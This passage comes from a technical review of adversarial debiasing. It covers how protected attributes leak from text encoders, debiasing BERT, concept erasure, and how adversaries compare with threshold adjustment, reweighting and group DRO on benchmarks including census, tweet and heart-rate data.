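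Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why levelling down is so common. A criterion such as equalised odds requires only that two rates match, at any level, and developers then choose the most accurate model that satisfies it. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy usually means changing the predictions the model is least sure of in both groups, which helps the worse-off group but harms the better-off one. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this on Adult with a different method, the reductions approach of Agarwal and colleagues. Equalising the share of high earners recognised raised that share for women and lowered it for men, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it did not rise for women.

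Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. The ordinary classifier recognised about 63% of high-earning men and 55% of high-earning women. A minimum of 63% for both would have required it to find about 47 more of the women, without requiring it to miss more of the men. It would also have produced more false positives among women, and someone would have to decide whether the improvement was worth that. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that standard fairness reports hide this choice because they show only the gap between two groups' rates, not the rates themselves.

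### Unstable training

In Zhang and colleagues' first attempts, training got stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves, and the models often came out closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They then increased the weight on the adversary over time, which helped. They set $\alpha=\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and made the predictor's step size $\eta$ proportional to $1/t$. By step 10,000 the weight has risen from 1 to 100. Because the step size shrinks faster than $\alpha$ grows, the product $\alpha\eta$ tends to zero, which keeps the updates from growing too large. They still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", and poor settings quickly lead to divergence.

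These difficulties also affect the software. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, fixes $\alpha$ at 0.1 by default instead of increasing it. It also applies the projection to each layer's weights separately. This is stricter than the published rule because no layer's update may help the adversary, even if another layer's update offsets it. The documentation for AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, a version for language tasks, calls training adversarial networks "extremely difficult" and recommends small steps and an adversary that starts with small weights. Defrance and colleagues observe that researchers tend to compare new methods with a small set of methods from 2016 to 2019, so a badly tuned adversary can make a newer method look better than it is.

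The first example in *Adversarial Mitigation*, a user guide for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, shows how badly adversarial training can do with the toolkit's default settings. The classifier, trained on Adult for demographic parity, predicts a high income for about 2% of women and 52% of men, a gap nearly three times that of Zhang and colleagues' classifier before debiasing. The guide warns of mode collapse on this dataset, in which the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer.

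A tuned run in Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* increases $\alpha$ with $\sqrt t$, shrinks the step size and checks the model every 50 steps. At the first three checks, accuracy was 61%, 80% and 81%, while the share of people predicted to have high incomes was 60%, 5% and 9%. Training stopped at the third check because accuracy was above 80% and the gap between women's and men's shares was below 3 points. On the test data, the final model was 80.6% accurate and predicted high incomes for about 7% of women and 10% of men, a gap of 3.3 points. In Zhang and colleagues' test set, 11% of women and 30% of men actually have high incomes. The model's gap was small largely because it failed to identify most of the high-earning men.

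## What adversarial training leaves behind in text encoders

The adversary in the income experiment received only the classifier's output, so the hidden layers could keep information about sex that the output did not reveal. This matters more for text, because developers often reuse one encoder for many tasks, and every new classifier can use any information in its encodings. Researchers therefore gave the adversary the encoding itself. By the end of training, such an adversary often predicts the protected attribute no better than chance, yet a new classifier trained on the same encodings can still recover it.

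### Moving the adversary inside the model

The model now has two parts. An encoder $h$ turns a text $x$ into a list of numbers, $h(x)$, and a classifier $c$ uses that list to predict the label $y$. The adversary $a$ uses the same list to predict the protected attribute $z$. With $L$ for prediction error, the adversary minimises $L(a(h(x)),z)$, while the encoder and classifier minimise

$$L\bigl(c(h(x)),y\bigr)-\lambda\,L\bigl(a(h(x)),z\bigr).$$

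As in Ganin and Lempitsky's network, a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary carries this out.

Removing a protected attribute from a text encoding is more ambitious than removing it from a single output. If the encoding is independent of the attribute in a given population, so is anything computed from the encoding alone, and every classifier that uses only the encoding satisfies demographic parity on that population. But training then has to remove information about the attribute across hundreds of numbers instead of one.

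To check whether adversarial training removed the attribute, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encodings. Accuracy above chance is evidence of leakage. It gives only a lower bound on the leakage, since a better attacker might recover more.

### An adversary at 49% and an attacker at 56%

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this check on tweets. They chose two tasks with no obvious connection to who wrote the tweet. The first was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They used emojis to label the tweets, then deleted the emojis from the text. The second was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, after deleting the user names. Their encoder, an LSTM network, read each tweet one word at a time and represented it as 300 numbers.

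For race, Elazar and Goldberg used 166,000 training tweets that earlier researchers had classed as African-American English or Standard American English, based on the words and the author's location. They treated the two dialects as stand-ins for black and white authors, and acknowledged that this is an extreme case because the language is so predictive of the label. For gender and age (18 to 34, or 35 and over), they used 160,000 tweets in a collection covering 436 users, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn. They balanced every dataset so that a random guess about the task or the attribute would be right half the time.

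The encoders leaked the attribute even in balanced data, where knowing it could not help with the task. Adding an adversary reduced the leakage but did not remove it.

| Task and attribute | Task accuracy, no adversary | Task accuracy, with adversary | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
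| Mentions, race | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary finished within four percentage points of chance in all four cases. For sentiment and race, it guessed race correctly 49.0% of the time after 50 passes through the data. The attacker, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%. It reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

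Measured from the 50% baseline, adversarial training removed 59% of the leakage for sentiment and race, but only 16% for gender and 22% for age. Anyone looking only at the adversary's accuracy would have concluded that the training had removed nearly all the leakage.

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

The encoder only has to fool the current adversary. Suppose it outputs $+1$ for one group and $-1$ for the other, and the adversary learns that rule. The encoder can then swap the signs, so the adversary is wrong every time until it learns the new rule, and then swap them back. The adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, but a new classifier trained on any one version of the encoder would be right every time. Real encoders don't swap signs this neatly, but they can change faster than the adversary learns. An attacker trained afterward has an easier task because the encoder no longer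 changes. The entropy proof doesn't apply here because it requires even the best possible adversary to fail.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the discrepancy arose because the encoder had learned to hide race only in the training tweets. New attackers trained on nine-tenths of those tweets still reached 58% to 64% accuracy on the rest across the four cases, so overfitting was not the explanation. Rare words seem to be part of the cause, since the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder had seen too seldom to adjust properly. Most of the leakage came from the part of the encoder that combines words. Attacker accuracy was 67.8% when a leaky version of that part was paired with better-cleaned word vectors, and 59.3% with the opposite pairing.

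*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a 2019 follow-up by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, weakens the findings on gender and age. They tested attackers trained on the original tweets on text from other sources. Accuracy was 50.7% and 52.6% for gender on two other sets of tweets, and 50.3% for age on hotel reviews. The main exception was age in blogs, at 55.1%. Attackers did about as badly on encoders trained without an adversary, so they had apparently learned quirks of one collection of tweets. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such leakage would not bias decisions about new texts. That seems right for a classifier that relies on the same quirks, but someone with labelled text from the new source could train a new attacker on it, which might do better. The follow-up did not retest race, where the evidence of leakage was strongest.

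### Larger, stronger and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to reduce leakage by enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to between 500 and 8,000. For sentiment and race, no size reduced leakage below the original 56.0%, but for gender the largest reduced it from 58.5% to 55.4%. Raising the adversary's weight $\lambda$ reduced leakage for gender and age but not for race, and at $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier learned nothing.

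Training against five adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights, cut leakage further, to 54.8% for race and 54.1% for gender. With ten adversaries, the model could not learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg also built a skewed version of the data in which race correlated with sentiment, as it might in a real dataset. On this data, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Sentiment accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.5% with five adversaries, although some of the lost accuracy had probably come from using race as a clue.

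Random starting weights don't ensure that the adversaries look for different things. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty for overlap:

$$\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl\lVert A_i^{\top}A_j\bigr\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $A_i$ holds the $i$-th adversary's internal representations of the texts. The penalty sums the squared entries of each product, so it is large when two adversaries rely on similar patterns and zero when their representations are orthogonal.

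They tested three diverse adversaries on tweets from the same source. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, while the test data were balanced. An ordinary classifier's true positive rates differed by 31.8 points between the dialects. One adversary reduced this gap to 13.0 points, three ordinary ones to 12.0 and three diverse ones to 8.4. Results also varied less between runs with the diverse adversaries. Accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%, because a model that treats dialect as a sign of mood does badly when the two are unrelated. We shouldn't expect this gain when the test data are as skewed as the training data.

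Debiasing hardly changed the encodings. A linear attacker recovered the dialect from the last hidden layer 85.6% of the time before debiasing and 84.5% afterwards. When the attacker used the classifier's output instead, its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 61.1%. Han and colleagues attribute the small change in the encodings partly to their set-up, which trained two new layers on top of DeepMoji, a frozen encoder that other researchers had trained on more than a billion tweets. They conclude that removing dialect information from the encodings would require training the pre-trained model itself against the adversary.

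### Whether leakage makes decisions unfair

Han and colleagues' classifier became much fairer, although its encodings leaked almost as much about the protected attribute as before. This is possible because a classifier doesn't have to use everything in its input. If an encoding consists of a credit score and a person's colour, a lender can ignore the colour. It can even use the colour to make decisions fairer, as the debiased model in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic example did by giving group membership a negative weight.

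*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares several debiasing methods on the skewed tweets and on short online biographies. For the biographies, the task is to predict a person's profession, and the protected attribute is gender. One method, Gate, gives the model the protected attribute directly and trains it on balanced data. Another, a contrastive method, trains the encoder to mix the groups' encodings together. The gap in the table is the typical difference in true positive rates between groups.

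| Method | Gap, tweets | Leakage, tweets | Gap, biographies | Leakage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Gate | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Contrastive | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |

Gate has full leakage and is among the fairest methods on both datasets. On the biographies, the contrastive method leaks least and has the largest gap. Shen and colleagues report correlations between clean encodings and fair decisions of 0.07 for tweets and $-0.22$ for biographies. These figures are rough because they come from five groups of methods and random samples based on five runs of each method. The result for Gate is more convincing, since one example is enough to show that full leakage and a small gap can occur together.

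Conversely, an encoding that leaks nothing about a protected attribute guarantees demographic parity, but not every fairness criterion. In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg argue that on balanced data it also guarantees equalised odds. This doesn't follow, because a lender can approve two groups at the same rate but choose less accurately in one of them, which is Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. If there are equal numbers of blue and green applicants, and half of each group would repay, the lender could approve every blue applicant who would repay and the same number of green applicants at random. The decisions would reveal nothing about an applicant's colour, but green applicants who would repay would have only a 50% chance of a loan, which violates equalised odds.

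Leakage matters most when someone reuses the encoder. Suppose an employer takes an encoder built for sentiment and trains a hiring classifier on it, using past decisions that favoured white applicants. If the encodings reveal race, the new classifier can learn to use race, even if the original sentiment classifier was fair.

An encoding's lack of leakage is guaranteed only for the population on which it was checked. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), which uses admission to academic programmes as an example, proves that no representation can ensure demographic parity for every classifier built on it and every population, unless it encodes everyone identically. Otherwise, some member of one group has a different encoding from some member of the other. In a population made up mostly of people like those two, a classifier could separate the groups almost perfectly. An organisation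 that reuses an encoder therefore has to test the new classifier on the people it will affect.

### Debiasing BERT before anyone reuses it

A developer who wants one fair encoder for many tasks could debias it before releasing it. Ernst, Marton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning* with BERT, an early language model trained to fill in masked words. They continued that training on the first sentences of biographies while an adversary tried to predict the described person's gender from a hidden layer. The objective was the same as before, with the masked words as the label and gender as the protected attribute.

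They froze ten of BERT's 13 layers (by their count) and trained the rest for two epochs, which took about 18 hours on one modest GPU. They then discarded the adversary.

The fairness test compared the model's completions of sentences about women and men on sentiment, which is the overall tone of a sentence, and regard, which is the attitude it expresses towards the person. The scores below are z-scores for the difference between women and men, and those above 1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the words in a text, so lower is better. The control model had the extra training without the adversary.

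| Model | Perplexity | Negative sentiment | Positive sentiment | Negative regard | Positive regard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 14.07 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Control | 9.72 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Debiased, $\lambda=1$ | 9.78 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Debiased, $\lambda=3$ | 9.96 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The control is the right comparison because extra training alone accounts for the improvement in perplexity. The adversary raised perplexity by only 0.06 to 0.24 relative to the control, and it clearly reduced the differences in negative sentiment and positive regard. Most of the improvement in positive sentiment over the original came from the extra training. The difference in negative regard was not significant for any model.

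A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size. Zero may not be the right target either, because the real Wikipedia endings of the same sentences scored 2.7 for negative sentiment and 3.0 for positive regard. Ernst and colleagues measured only the model's behaviour, so their results don't show how much gender information a new attacker could recover.

Ernst and colleagues then trained the debiased models to predict professions from other biographies. The gap in true positive rates between women and men was smaller than for the original or the control, but accuracy was also lower. Part of the accuracy loss came from freezing more layers than usual during the new training, which made the model less able to learn the task. They did this to avoid undoing the debiasing, because only the last few layers had trained against the adversary. A method that balanced the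 task's training data gave a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The test also favoured transfer, because the debiasing and the new task used biographies from the same collection.

### Debiasing without group labels

Training any of these adversaries requires a group label for each text, which developers often don't have. Privacy law may forbid collecting these labels, or users may not want to provide them. Some recent methods rely on signs of bias instead.

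Orgad and Belinkov proposed a forerunner, *BLIND* (2022), in which a second model predicts, without seeing the task's labels, whether the main model will get an example right. If this is easy to predict, the main model may be relying on a shortcut, so BLIND gives the example less weight. They had first tried adversarial training but found it "highly unstable and impractical".

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) attached a detector to every layer of the encoder to predict whether the main model would classify each example correctly. It flagged the examples with the most confident predictions of success, along with those the main model got wrong. An adversary at each layer then tried to tell flagged examples from the rest, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to make them indistinguishable. On tweet sentiment, this cut BERT's gap between dialects from 24.3 points to 13.7 and lowered accuracy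 from 77.1% to 76.6%. On professions, the gender gap fell from 13.5 points to 10.1 and accuracy from 86.9% to 85.7%. The method used no group labels, either for training or for deciding when to stop. It stopped at the last point where accuracy was at least 98% of its maximum.

These are good results for a method that uses no group labels, but the explanation for them is weaker. Yin and colleagues take the detectors' accuracy of over 79% on the sentiment task as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts. But BERT was right about 77% of the time on the test set, so a detector that always predicted that BERT was right might do nearly as well. They also report that their method often beats methods that use group labels, but the ones they compared it with remove information from the encodings with linear projections, and they did not include an adversary trained on group labels.

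Another source of information is what users write about themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, used "About me" texts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the task was to predict whether an answer would be rated helpful. Their method edits finished encodings, so it is not in-training mitigation. It finds the 50 directions in which the encodings of answers vary most closely with the encodings of their authors' profiles, and removes them:

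$$\hat x=(I-UU^{\top})\,x,$$

where the columns of $U$ are those directions.

Without country labels, this technique reduced the gap between countries on Stack Overflow, a programming site, from 11.5 points to 2.0, averaged over BERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With labels, it reduced the gap to 3.4. Accuracy fell by 2.3 points without labels and by 0.6 with them, at least partly because the version without labels removed more directions. That version did much less for gender, because profiles help only with the attributes they reveal. On SuperUser, another of the sites, the gender gap fell only from 11.6 points to 10.4, and on Stack Overflow it grew from 0.3 to 1.5.

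### Leakage in newer models

The problem persists in larger models. Shao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, who found that language models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues in conversation when users have not stated their group. The models encode the inferred demographics internally, and these affect the models' responses.

Much of the recent work on removing such information edits encodings after the encoder has been trained. Many of the methods are linear, and these can fail completely against a nonlinear attacker. Suppose an encoding has two numbers, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the signs match for one group and differ for the other. Neither number alone helps predict the group, and no linear attacker can beat chance on all four combinations, but an attacker that multiplies the two numbers is always right.

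Adversarial fine-tuning can use a nonlinear adversary, but it still leaves information behind. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that a suitable classifier could partly recover protected attributes even after costly fine-tuning of the language model. They replace the adversary with a formula, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how far smooth functions of the encoding vary together with functions of the attribute. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the two are independent. In its basic form, their objective is to minimise

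$$\operatorname{HSIC}(\text{encoding},\text{attribute})-\operatorname{HSIC}(\text{encoding},\text{task label}).$$

This method has no second network that could fall behind the encoder, but its formula still has to be estimated from a limited sample. Akbari and colleagues remove the attribute in stages and measure how much task accuracy drops at each stage. The drop was smaller for more capable language models, whose encodings keep the attribute and the task information more separate.

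*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (July 2025) still described the general problem as largely open. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) notes that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover. It proposes an encoder with a proof of removal, but the proof relies on conditions about the whole population of texts. A developer with a finite dataset still needs to train a new attacker, preferably several kinds, before treating an encoding as free of the attribute.

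## Adversarial debiasing compared with simpler fairness methods

Adversaries are hard to train and leave behind some information about protected attributes, so they need to balance fairness and accuracy better than simpler methods. In most of the comparisons below they do worse, although the largest study in favour of adjusting thresholds after training did not include them. The best remaining argument for training-time methods is that the law may let an employer use people's race or sex when building a model but not when deciding on an applicant.

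### The error that demographic parity forces on any method

Some of the accuracy lost to a fairness method is the price of the criterion itself. For demographic parity, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a minimum. It depends on the groups' base rates, meaning the share of each group whose true label is positive. Call these $p_0$ and $p_1$. A classifier that satisfies demographic parity gives a positive prediction to the same share $q$ of both groups. If $FP_a$ is the share of group $a$ that wrongly gets a positive prediction and $FN_a$ the share that wrongly gets a negative one, then $q=p_a+FP_a-FN_a$, and so

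$$|q-p_a| = |FP_a-FN_a| \le FP_a+FN_a = \text{Err}_a.$$

Adding the two groups' error rates gives

$$\text{Err}_0+\text{Err}_1 \ge |q-p_0|+|p_1-q| \ge |p_1-p_0|.$$

The last step holds because the distance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ through $q$ can't be shorter than the direct distance. The two error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in base rates, and one of them is at least half that difference. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it applies to adversaries, penalties and thresholds. At the loan desk, 80% of blue and 40% of green applicants would repay, so the error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points. Approving the best six applicants of each colour gives an error rate of 20% for both groups, and approving the best four gives 40% for blue and 0% for green. Both rules reach the minimum sum of 40 points.

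In the Adult test set, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men have high incomes. Under demographic parity, the error rates for the two sexes must therefore add up to at least 19.1 points, so at least one sex must have an error rate of about 9.6% or more. This holds even for a model with access to everyone's true income. Such a model could predict a high income for 30.0% of each sex, which would produce about 1,035 false positives among women and lower overall accuracy by 6.4 points. It could instead predict a high income for 10.9% of each sex, which would miss about 2,070 high-earning men and lower overall accuracy by 12.7 points. Both options add 19.1 points to one sex's error rate, and the first reduces overall accuracy less only because the data contain half as many women as men.

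The bound is less useful for judging a real classifier. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary classifier misclassified 7.1% of women and 17.4% of men. These error rates add up to 24.5 points, which is already above the minimum, so the bound doesn't rule out another classifier that reaches demographic parity with no more total error.

If a classifier narrows the gap in positive predictions without closing it, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this with an adversary on a cleaned version of the Adult dataset, where the base rates differ by 19.7 points. They trained a network with three hidden layers, fed the output of the last hidden layer to the adversary, and varied the adversary's weight. The last column of the table below subtracts the remaining gap from 19.7.

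| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in positive predictions | Minimum possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

An adversary weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. It also raised the minimum sum of error rates by 0.4 points and the actual sum by 6.5. Most of that loss came from setting the adversary's weight too high and wasn't required for demographic parity, since the model with a weight of 5 was almost as fair.

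### Equalised odds costs a perfect classifier nothing

Equalised odds has no such minimum. As in the loan example, a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group.

Equalising these rates reduces accuracy when predictions are imperfect and one group is easier to predict than the other. Suppose a lender's score lets it approve 90% of blue repayers and 10% of blue defaulters, but at best 70% of green repayers and 30% of green defaulters. The lender could equalise the rates by tossing a coin for a random half of the blue applicants. The coin approves 50% of them whether or not they would repay, so the lender now approves 70% of blue repayers (half of 90 plus half of 50) and 30% of blue defaulters (half of 10 plus half of 50). This is levelling down, because decisions about blue applicants get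 worse while those about green applicants don't improve. A better score for green applicants would remove the need for it, whereas under demographic parity no improvement in prediction can lower the minimum loss of accuracy.

*The Pokémon Theorem (2026)* shows that when base rates differ between groups, cleaning one set of features to satisfy both criteria removes all of their predictive value. To satisfy both, the features must contain no information about the group, either overall or among people with the same true label.

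### Adjusting thresholds after training

Threshold adjustment begins with an ordinary model that gives each person a score. Using a sample with known labels and groups, the developer chooses a separate cut-off for each group to minimise mistakes while keeping the fairness gap within a tolerance. The model stays the same. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning (2025)* summarises proofs that the best possible rule uses group-specific cut-offs for demographic parity and for equality of opportunity. For equalised odds, the best rule may also need some randomisation.

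In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether equalised odds is better achieved during training, as many researchers have assumed of fairness in general, and found no support for this. The usual reason for the assumption, repeated in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)*, is that the model can optimise accuracy and fairness together during training.

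Cruz and Hardt argued that earlier comparisons had two flaws. First, researchers usually set thresholds to close the gap exactly, while rival methods left some of it open and kept more accuracy as a result. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a version of threshold adjustment that allows a gap of any chosen size. Second, the rival methods often started from a better model. A fair model built on a strong learning algorithm can beat adjusted thresholds on a weak one, and the improvement is then wrongly attributed to the fairness method instead of the algorithm.

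Cruz and Hardt address this with "unprocessing", which means choosing new thresholds for a fairness-trained model purely to maximise accuracy, undoing its fairness. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 38 points, and model B, trained for fairness, is 80% accurate with a gap of 10. Neither is clearly better, since A is more accurate and B has the smaller gap. If B reaches only 81% after unprocessing, A's underlying scores are better, and we should expect A to match or beat B once we adjust A's thresholds to reduce its gap to 10 points.

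The main experiment used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, covering income, employment, health insurance, commuting time and changes of address. Each dataset had between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, and the protected attribute was race, with four groups. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models for each task, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method (or no fairness method). The in-training methods were FairGBM, which adds fairness constraints to boosted decision trees, and two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach. Further tests on two racial groups and on a medical survey brought the total to 11,000 models.

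On every task, the single model with the most accurate scores matched or beat all the other models at each level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals, once its thresholds were adjusted to that level. Among the fairness methods, those applied during training did better than those that altered the data beforehand, but adjusting thresholds did at least as well as either.

On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a fairness method rather than an ordinary model. On two of these, the method was training on altered data, and on the third it was one of the reductions methods. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods had found better scores, perhaps because they used more computing power. The slower reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model. So a fairness method can still be worth running to get a good model, even if the developer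 then sets the thresholds separately.

Hardt helped invent threshold adjustment, so he had an interest in the result, but he and Cruz tried a wide range of settings for the competing methods, which makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation. A bigger limitation is that they did not test adversarial debiasing. There is an indirect argument that it would also have done worse than threshold adjustment. Hardt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that if a score is close to the best possible one, adjusting its thresholds is close to optimal among all classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, including those trained against an adversary. Boosted trees probably come close to the best possible score on census tables. Cruz and Hardt make no such claim for text or images, where developers have more reason to use adversaries.

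### Adversaries against other in-training methods

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) tested adversarial training, but only against other in-training methods. The benchmark covers 14 datasets, mostly tables and photographs of faces, and took 45,079 training runs and 14,428 hours of GPU time. It compared an ordinary model against models trained with direct penalties on the fairness gap, two penalties on statistical dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, and two adversarial methods. One of the dependence penalties was HSIC, which Akbari and colleagues later applied to text encodings.

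HSIC gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy overall, though it did less well on images. For methods other than adversarial debiasing, a larger fairness weight generally meant a smaller gap, so a developer could choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results, and increasing the adversary's weight did not reliably make the model fairer. A developer would have to train many models, with no guarantee that one would be acceptable.

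LAFTR also uses an adversary, and its fairness was the steadiest of any method during training, so not every adversary is unstable. Its adversary tries to predict the group from an internal representation, and the model must also be able to reconstruct the original input from that representation. The reconstruction task may steady the training, but the benchmark doesn't isolate its effect. Han, Chi and colleagues used plain gradient reversal, without the projection that Celis and Keswani found so helpful, so they didn't test Zhang and colleagues' full update rule.

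During training, fairness varied more than accuracy for nearly every method on tabular and image data. On a set of online comments, accuracy varied more. Han, Chi and colleagues got good results by reducing the step size on a schedule and stopping once it was very small, which is simpler than watching for a point where the results happen to be good.

There are also reasons to distrust many older comparisons. Five earlier papers reported accuracies on the Adult dataset that differ by up to 17 points, largely because the data was prepared differently. Most fairness methods reduce accuracy by far less than that. Some popular datasets also show little of the bias that fairness methods are meant to reduce. On one census employment task, an ordinary model's rates of positive predictions for women and men differed by just 0.6 points, which left almost no gap for a fairness method to close.

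A later comparison on the Adult dataset is consistent with the benchmark. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer (2025)* proposes a penalty based on the distance between the groups' predictions and compares it with a simple demographic parity penalty and with adversarial debiasing.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap among people with the same true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity penalty | 82.4% ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 points | 20.2 ± 1.1 points |
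| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |

The adversary was the least accurate of the three methods, and its results varied by far the most. In Han, Chi and colleagues' benchmark, a model with no debiasing had a gap of 16.7 points in positive predictions on Adult. The set-ups differ, but the adversary's gap of 16.3 points suggests that it often achieved little. The three-way comparison was made by people promoting a rival method, and its results may reflect the tuning as much as the adversarial approach itself. Still, needing expert tuning to work would be a practical disadvantage.

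### Reweighting, group-robust training and a heart-rate model

Two other methods are even simpler than a penalty. Reweighting gives examples from an under-represented group more influence in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) tracks each group's error and gives more influence to the group with the highest error.

In *FairTune*, Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with an adversary on PPG-GPT, a model for reading the pulse signals that watches, phones and hospital monitors record by shining light on the skin. Kataria and others had trained it on more than 200 million signal segments, mostly from intensive care. Panchumarthi and colleagues further trained its smallest version (19 million parameters) to estimate heart rate on one dataset, then tested it on another. The three datasets were DaLiA (wrist sensors), BUT-PPG (phone cameras)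 and MIMIC (intensive care monitors). The study measured the fairness gap as the difference in average error between men and women, in beats per minute.

| Trained on, tested on | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist, phone | 2.36 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Wrist, hospital | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Phone, wrist | 6.99 | 6.86 | 7.12 | 7.15 |
| Phone, hospital | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.89 |
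| Hospital, phone | 4.93 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 4.85 |
| Hospital, wrist | 6.75 | 7.59 | 7.33 | 8.01 |

In the six tests Panchumarthi and colleagues report, the adversary and group DRO each widened the gap in four, and reweighting widened it in three. These figures don't support the paper's claim that all three methods consistently reduced the gap. Some of the changes are tiny and several of the confidence intervals are wide, so a safer conclusion is that no method worked reliably when the data came from a new device.

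The large reductions also need a closer look. In the test from hospital monitors to phones, group DRO cut the gap from 4.93 to 2.03, but the average error rose from 21.1 beats per minute to 37.9 for women and from 16.2 to 36.1 for men. The smaller gap doesn't justify such large increases in error for both sexes. In the test from wrist to phone, all three methods reduced errors for both sexes, and reweighting cut the overall error by 30%. But women made up 54% of the wrist data, so reweighting changed each person's influence by less than 10%. Such a small change seems unlikely to have caused such a large improvement, especially since the confidence interval for the ordinary model's error ran from 12.6 to 25.9 beats per minute.

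When training and test data came from the same source, errors were much lower and the comparison is cleaner. The adversary widened the gap on the wrist data from 0.49 to 0.87, barely changed it on the other two datasets, and slightly reduced overall accuracy on all three. Group DRO nearly closed the gap on the phone data, from 3.15 to 0.18, but mainly by raising the error for women from 8.4 to 10.8. The error for men fell from 11.5 to 11.0. Reweighting did not reduce accuracy, but it narrowed the gap only on the wrist data.

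Panchumarthi and colleagues wanted to make the adversary uncertain about each person's sex, but their published formula adds its uncertainty to the loss. Since training reduces the loss, this would make the adversary more certain. The formula may be a misprint. Even if it is, the measured difference between the model's internal representations of men and women fell by only 0.5% with the adversary, compared with 13% with reweighting. FairTune is therefore weak evidence against a well-built adversary, though it shows how easily an adversary can fail without anybody noticing.

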